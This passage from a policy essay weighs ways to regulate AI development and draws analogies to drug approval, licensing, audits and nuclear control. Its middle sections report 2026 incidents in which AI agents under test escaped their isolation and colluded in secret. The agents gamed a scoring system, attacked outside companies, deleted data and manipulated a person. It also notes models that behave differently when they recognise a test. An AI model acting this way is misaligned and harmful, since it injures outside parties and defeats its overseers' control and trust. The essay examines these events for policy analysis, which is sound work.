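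But an exemption can shrink over time. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, warned in October 2026 that a bill drafted by Anthropic would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" because it used a threshold of 10^25 operations, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He has a point about the threshold, because at the price projected for 2029, 10^25 operations would cost about $3 million, which many start-ups could afford. Congress could fix this by also exempting companies below a minimum revenue, as SB 53 does for its heavier duties.

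Rules can also hurt start-ups that are exempt from them, because many start-ups build on free open-weight models from larger companies. Ng pointed out that nobody knew how to stop users from retraining such a model to remove its safeguards, so a developer liable for the results might stop publishing models.

But use-based rules burden small firms too. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that such rules can be as onerous as rules on models, or more so, because every organisation that adopts AI has to comply. Only five to ten American companies build frontier models, while a rule on AI in hiring could apply to any small business that buys software to sort CVs. The cost of complying also discourages customers, which hurts the developers that a use-based approach is supposed to spare. So the small-firm argument supports exemptions and simple rules more than it supports regulating use instead of development.

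### Existing law and resilience

Fraud, discrimination and assault are illegal whether or not the offender uses AI. Perault would therefore spend money on enforcing existing laws before passing new ones, for example by training prosecutors and helping agencies share information. This would often work well. A bank that unlawfully refuses loans to women is easy to identify and usually has money to pay.

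Relying on existing law would not exempt developers, because it also applies to the companies that make a technology, as the lawsuits against Tesla and Character.AI show. It works less well when the culprit is abroad, anonymous or unable to pay. Officials may also lack the expertise to find a danger in advance. After AI models escaped their test environments in 2026, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank usually wary of regulation, wrote that the risks from frontier models are real and that existing government institutions are poorly equipped to evaluate them.

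Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to invest in resilience rather than regulate models or rely on enforcement alone. Resilience is the ability to withstand attacks whatever tools the attackers use. For example, companies that sell synthetic DNA could screen orders more carefully, and hospitals and grid operators could use AI to find their own security flaws. When the internet gave criminals new ways to attack computers, society responded mainly by improving software and fixing flaws faster, rather than by restricting who could have a computer.

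They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson (2026), who by their account argues in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that AI's unpredictable dangers justify stopping companies from selling some products. They accept that checks before release, done well, could give defenders time to prepare, so there is less disagreement than their title suggests. Strengthening thousands of hospitals takes years, so even a few months' warning is useful, but only if somebody uses them to fix things. They also admit that the US government has invested little in resilience so far, which makes it risky to rely on resilience alone.

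### How a16z's position has changed

In February 2025, Perault of a16z wanted regulators "to stay far away from AI model development", according to Marketplace's *The case for a comprehensive federal law to oversee AI* (2025). The firm's later plan for Congress, *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, still begins with punishing harmful uses, but also includes several measures that affect developers.

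| Subject | What the roadmap accepts | What it rejects or limits |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | A public list of "AI model facts" | Disclosing trade secrets or a model's trained parameters; any duty on "less powerful" models |
| Catastrophic risk | A federal office that tests models for abilities relevant to national security | Responses that rest on "headlines" rather than evidence |
| Children | Parental controls, and procedures for users who mention suicide | Blanket bans on use by minors |
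| Who regulates | Congress leads on model development | State rules on development; states keep their power over harmful use |

This is a real change, because a compulsory disclosure about a model is a product rule. But the "model facts" are modest, covering only who built the model, when it came out, the period its training data covers, its intended uses, the kinds of input and output it handles, its languages and its terms of service. A customer couldn't learn from them whether the model can help with a cyberattack or how it performed in safety tests. The federal office would test for abilities such as helping with biological attacks or evading human control, but the roadmap doesn't propose requiring models to pass before release. Exempting "less powerful" models would also require defining power, the same problem that a16z raises against other people's rules.

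Two of the largest developers now want more than regulation of use. OpenAI called in 2026 for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation". Anthropic proposed a testing regime modelled on the FAA, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Large developers could benefit from rules that smaller rivals struggle to meet, and a16z's policy podcast has discussed licensing as a risk for this reason. The Institute found a different weakness in OpenAI's plan, which explains how federal law would override state law in far more detail than how to measure a model's dangers.

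The firm a16z still opposes state rules on how companies build models. Its *Who Regulates AI?* argues that one large state could end up setting the rules for the whole country. That is a reasonable argument for a federal law, but if Congress overrode the states without passing its own rules, nobody in the United States would regulate development. A House draft bill from June 2026 was meant to avoid that gap. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, it would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks, and bar states for three years from passing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models".

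## Which AI harms arise before release or beyond a user's control?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. An agent is an AI model that carries out long tasks with little human direction, using programs and other tools. Nobody at OpenAI had asked for the attack, and no customer was involved. By mid-September, Anthropic, Meta and Google had disclosed that their models had entered outside companies' systems during tests. These cases are a problem for the view that governments should regulate only how people use AI, because the harm came before anyone outside the developer had used the model.

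### Break-ins during testing

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the attack on its premises, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on cybersecurity exercises. They ran on several models, including one that OpenAI used only internally. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and sent over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Many had accidentally received unsolvable exercises, so they looked for ways to make the automated scoring system pass them anyway. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked. According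 to Wijk and colleagues, these agents realised that the attack was unethical and outside their task.

On July 30, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three break-ins. The company later found a fourth and published an assessment of all four in September. All of them happened in exercises built by the same outside partner. The instructions described the exercises as simulations without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the internet. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, downloading user data and deleting records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. An internal research model stopped when it identified its target as real, but it usually continued when Anthropic reran the episode.

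Anthropic at first described these cases as closer to operational failures. After further analysis, it blamed the models more, because they had explained away evidence that the internet was real and had taken harmful actions to finish a task. When researchers edited the record to make the setting look more real, Mythos 5 still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. But Anthropic also believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the tests had been offline as intended.

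Meta's case was similar. A testing contractor's configuration mistake gave the model internet access, and the model exploited a weakness in an outside service, according to *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (Ortutay, 2026). The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

Problems also arose in tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, which allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards to find out the most that the models could do. Ortutay reports that some agents then targeted real people and organisations, and that one invented online identities to pressure a person into approving malicious code. So moving dangerous tests from companies to a public body would not be enough to make them safe.

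### What existing kinds of rule would have covered

Laws against computer crime are use-based rules, and they would cover a criminal who told a released model to attack Hugging Face. But the main American statute applies to people who intentionally enter a computer without permission, and no person intended to do that in these tests. A use-based rule could also require businesses to supervise the agents they run. That might prevent similar accidents after release, but it would not cover a model that only its developer has.

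A duty to isolate tests would govern how a company does its research, which Perault and other supporters of regulating use want to leave alone. This would be true even if a test were called a "use" by the developer and the duty were therefore classed as use-based.

A product rule would not have covered these incidents either, because a condition of release applies only when a developer wants to release something. It could even make such accidents more common. If a law required developers to test every model for hacking ability, they would run more hacking tests, often with the safeguards off. A law that requires dangerous tests should therefore also require developers to contain them, just as aviation rules limit where prototype aircraft can fly.

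California's SB 53 covers some risks from models that a developer uses internally, but it treats loss of control over a model as a reportable incident only if someone dies or is injured. A separate category of incident covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. An attack that only exposes data could fall outside both categories.

### California's lawsuit

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it.

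The complaint also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards. It alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and Google support OpenAI's description of the industry. But a danger that every company knows about is foreseeable, and under the reasoning in *Larsen*, foreseeability is a reason to take precautions.

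The state is relying on its laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance, a legal term for interference with rights that a community shares. Xinhua reports that it wants $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation of the first law. If a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities, the penalty would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000,

which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. The court could count violations differently, and California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices.

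The state's most important request is for an order requiring OpenAI to change how it works. If the state wins, that order could have much the same effect as a development-based rule, but it would bind only one company and come after the harm. As of early December, the court had not ruled on the allegations.

### When nobody can take the model back

Whether a company can correct a mistake after releasing a model depends on who holds the copies. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it, as Anthropic did in June 2026, but a developer that publishes an open-weight model can take down only its own copy.

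A carmaker that recalls 10,000 dangerous cars and repairs 99% of them removes about 99% of the danger. But if 10,000 people have downloaded a dangerous model and 99% of them delete it, the other 100 can still use it or publish it again, and they probably include anyone who wanted it for the dangerous ability. Theft of a closed model's trained parameters creates the same problem, which is why some laws on frontier models require protection against theft before release.

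This is a strong argument for testing a model's most dangerous abilities before publishing its parameters. The argument is weaker if anyone can already download other models with the same abilities, because blocking one more would prevent little harm.

Liability is also weak after release because someone who uses a model to cause a disaster won't be able to pay for the damage, which is Shavell's point about injurers with few assets. The threat of prison doesn't deter people who expect to die in their own attack.

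The law could instead make somebody else pay. Nuclear liability laws in many countries hold a plant's operator responsible for damage even if a supplier caused it, cap the operator's liability and require insurance. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports that researchers have considered such laws as a precedent for AI disasters. This approach suits a model that runs on its developer's computers, because the developer is the obvious operator. But anyone who downloads and runs an open-weight model is its operator, so claims would again fall on somebody who can't pay.

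Learning from accidents, as aviation has done, also works only if the early ones are small enough to survive. If a technology has ten hidden flaws and each is discovered through an accident that kills 200 people, 2,000 people die in the process. Few people would accept learning this way if each accident killed a million.

The 2026 incidents can support either side of this argument. They did limited damage (Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets), and the companies responded with stricter isolation and monitoring, which is how learning from small accidents is supposed to work. However, one of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last one. Nobody can know whether it was the last, but it would be reckless to assume that every future failure will be as mild.

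Companies also have to find out why a failure happened. Anthropic searched its training data for the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single cause. METR has called for independent investigations that would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the planned fix would work. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

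### Drug approval

Drug law is the most familiar form of pre-market approval, and Congress extended it to earlier stages after two disasters.

In 1937 an American company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The company had checked the mixture's flavour but not its toxicity, which no law required it to test. The government could seize the product only because the label called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol when it did not. In 1938 Congress required companies to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

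The second disaster involved thalidomide, a sedative first sold in West Germany in 1957, which caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies worldwide. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the drug for the FDA, kept it off the American market by repeatedly asking for better data. But the 1938 law left companies largely free to run trials as they liked. The American company seeking approval had given thalidomide to more than 1,000 doctors to try on their patients, some of whom had babies with defects.

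In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that a drug works, in addition to showing that it is safe, and strengthened the FDA's control over human trials. A company now has to submit its laboratory results and a trial plan, then wait 30 days before giving the drug to anyone. The FDA can block the trial during that time or stop it later. An ethics board must also review the plan, and participants have to consent. Chemists can still invent a molecule and study it in a test tube without the FDA's permission.

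The law is much looser about use. Once the FDA has approved a drug for one condition, doctors may prescribe it for others, which is called off-label use. Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford estimated in 2006 that off-label use accounted for about a fifth of prescriptions for common drugs in the United States, and that most of it had little or no scientific support. American drug law therefore controls trials and sales strictly but allows considerable freedom in use, which is nearly the opposite of what Perault recommends for AI. However, a trained doctor normally judges the risk of an off-label use for the patient, and most people who use a chatbot have nobody in that role.

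Drug approval depends on a stated purpose, and a general-purpose model doesn't have one. The rule on human trials is easier to adapt. Before running a test that could affect outsiders if it went wrong, an AI developer could submit a plan for isolating and monitoring it, and start after a fixed period unless the regulator objected. A 30-day wait for each test would be unworkable for companies that run thousands of them, so the regulator would probably have to approve a testing facility once and then inspect it.

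Requiring approval can also keep good products from people. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman found that the 1962 drug law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half. Later researchers found a smaller fall in Britain over the same period, so the law probably doesn't explain all of the American decline.

### Licensing developers

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wants AI developers to bear the same burden of proof as aircraft makers and reactor companies. Developers would need a licence, and before releasing a system they would have to show that it will not do certain things. Two of the dangers he raised with a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 were systems that copy themselves and systems that break into other computers. Three years later, models from several companies had broken into other computers.

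The most serious objection is that there is no agreed way to measure whether a model is safe. Anthropic says that its checks before release gave no warning of misalignment as severe as it found in these incidents, and that designing tests to predict how a model will behave in real use is still an open research problem. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident, that model took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. But the newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so a regulator couldn't tell from these results how often they would attack a real company.

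Even a perfect score would leave a lot of doubt. If a tester runs *n* independent trials and sees no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about

3 ÷ *n*,

at the usual 95% level of confidence. After 3,000 clean trials, a model might still fail once in 1,000 tasks. If customers gave it a million tasks a day, that would mean up to 1,000 failures a day. The formula also assumes that the trials resemble real use, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in one.

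Russell replies that a developer who cannot show that a system is safe should not release it. That would be right for a model that could plausibly cause a catastrophe, but applied to every model it would ban them all, since no developer can currently prove that a model is safe. A licence could start with simpler conditions. The sulfanilamide mixture would have failed an ordinary toxicity test on animals, and a check that the test computers were really offline would have prevented the four break-ins by Claude.

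The second objection is that large companies could capture the regulator and use licences to keep out competitors. American aviation has a bad example of this. Airlines once had to meet safety rules and also get a licence from the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled routes and fares. Between 1950 and 1974 the Board received 79 applications from companies wanting to enter the main scheduled airline business, and it granted none. Congress later abolished the Board but kept the safety certificates. The Board could reject an applicant because it thought the market had enough airlines, so an AI regulator should be able to refuse a licence only for published safety reasons.

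Large companies could still influence those safety reasons, because they employ many of the experts. The FAA's reliance on Boeing's own staff to assess the 737 MAX shows that depending on company experts can go wrong even when the regulator isn't trying to protect anyone from competition.

### Rules for the company

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan's proposal to use research spending to decide which companies to regulate would avoid some of these difficulties. A regulator could examine how a company protects its secrets, supervises its internal agents and decides whether to run a risky test. It wouldn't have to decide whether each model is safe, or which version counts as a new model. Bank supervisors similarly examine how a bank manages its lending instead of approving every loan.

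*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about what outside auditors should examine. It argues that risk depends on a company's computers and management as well as its models, and that a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it. The break-ins a few months later fit this description.

A rule for large companies would have covered OpenAI's internal model regardless of how much computing went into training it. But a contractor was involved in Meta's incident and in all of Anthropic's, and a contractor may spend too little on research for the rule to cover it. The law would therefore have to hold the developer responsible for tests that others run on its models. The rule also wouldn't cover a small company that builds a dangerous model cheaply, so a legislature might still need a separate rule for models with especially dangerous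 abilities.

### Evaluators inside companies

In autumn 2026 two developers began giving outside evaluators regular access. In October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access much like that of employees. It compared them to the examiners regulators station in banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto the evaluators' reports. In November OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These four groups publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

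These arrangements resemble the NRC's use of resident inspectors at nuclear plants, except that the NRC can order a plant to shut down. METR can only publish what it finds, and a company that dislikes the results can decline to renew its voluntary agreement.

The Hugging Face investigation shows both the value and the limits of this kind of access. OpenAI shared more than 1,000 unredacted transcripts, and the investigators, who took no payment, published embarrassing findings. OpenAI could remove any non-public information other than the basic terms of the agreement, but Wijk and colleagues say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where their report notes it. The agreed scope left out earlier incidents during training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure and the company's plans for preventing another attack. Because the report covers only one week, the public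 can't tell from it how many other weeks were similar.

Brundage and colleagues warn that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments. They want auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and the industry, and they propose a body to oversee auditors. They define four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and the fourth would let an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. The two highest levels aren't yet feasible. A law could help sooner if it guaranteed access and the right to publish, allowed redactions only for information that would help an attacker or a competitor, and let a regulator see the unredacted version.

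### Development abroad and the nuclear comparison

Any rule on development might drive the work to another country. This is less of a problem for product rules, because a foreign company has to meet them to sell its product there. Drug law extends this to testing. Companies run many trials abroad, but to support an American application, those trials must meet the FDA's standards for protecting patients and recording data. A government could similarly refuse to let a company sell a model unless the company had tested it securely, wherever the tests took place. That would give a company a reason to be careful only if it wanted to sell in that market. It wouldn't stop a foreign developer from publishing an open-weight model, or an agent under test abroad from attacking computers in another country.

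Because AI crosses borders easily, many researchers have looked to nuclear controls for ideas. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some of the comparisons are much sounder than others.

| Nuclear precedent | What carries over to AI | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Safety regulation of power plants | Risk limits set in advance, expert regulators, incident reports and compulsory insurance | Nobody can inspect a model's internal workings as engineers can inspect a reactor's |
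| International inspections | Common standards and joint research | Inspectors can find nuclear material more easily than software |
| Control of uranium | A few firms make the most advanced chips, which are physical goods | Chips aren't radioactive, so they are easier to hide |
| Wartime secrecy about the bomb | A warning, since Soviet spies learned important secrets anyway | Private companies do most AI research, while governments ran the bomb projects |
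| The failed 1946 plan for international control | A warning that rivals will reject a plan that locks in one country's lead | Countries agree less about AI's dangers than they did about the bomb's after Hiroshima |

The first row is the most useful for domestic law, and Hatz finds that researchers are fairly optimistic about it. One of their proposals, taken from nuclear safety, would require developers to show that certain risks stay below a fixed limit. This is close to Russell's proposal and has the same weakness, because engineers can estimate how often a valve will stick but have no comparable figures for how often a model will attack a real company.

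Hatz argues that comparing two technologies can be valuable even when they differ, because the comparison can supply concepts, warn against mistakes and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. That is a good reason to study nuclear history, but a legislator choosing a particular rule needs a closer match. The review covers what researchers have proposed for AI, so it can't show which proposals would work.

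Hatz reports, from work on controlling chips, that published model parameters have no direct nuclear equivalent. A reactor design is useless without uranium, but someone who downloads a trained model can run it with a small fraction of the computing used to train it, and can often rent that computing by the hour. Controls on chips can therefore slow the training of a dangerous model, but they do much less to limit its use once the developer has published it.
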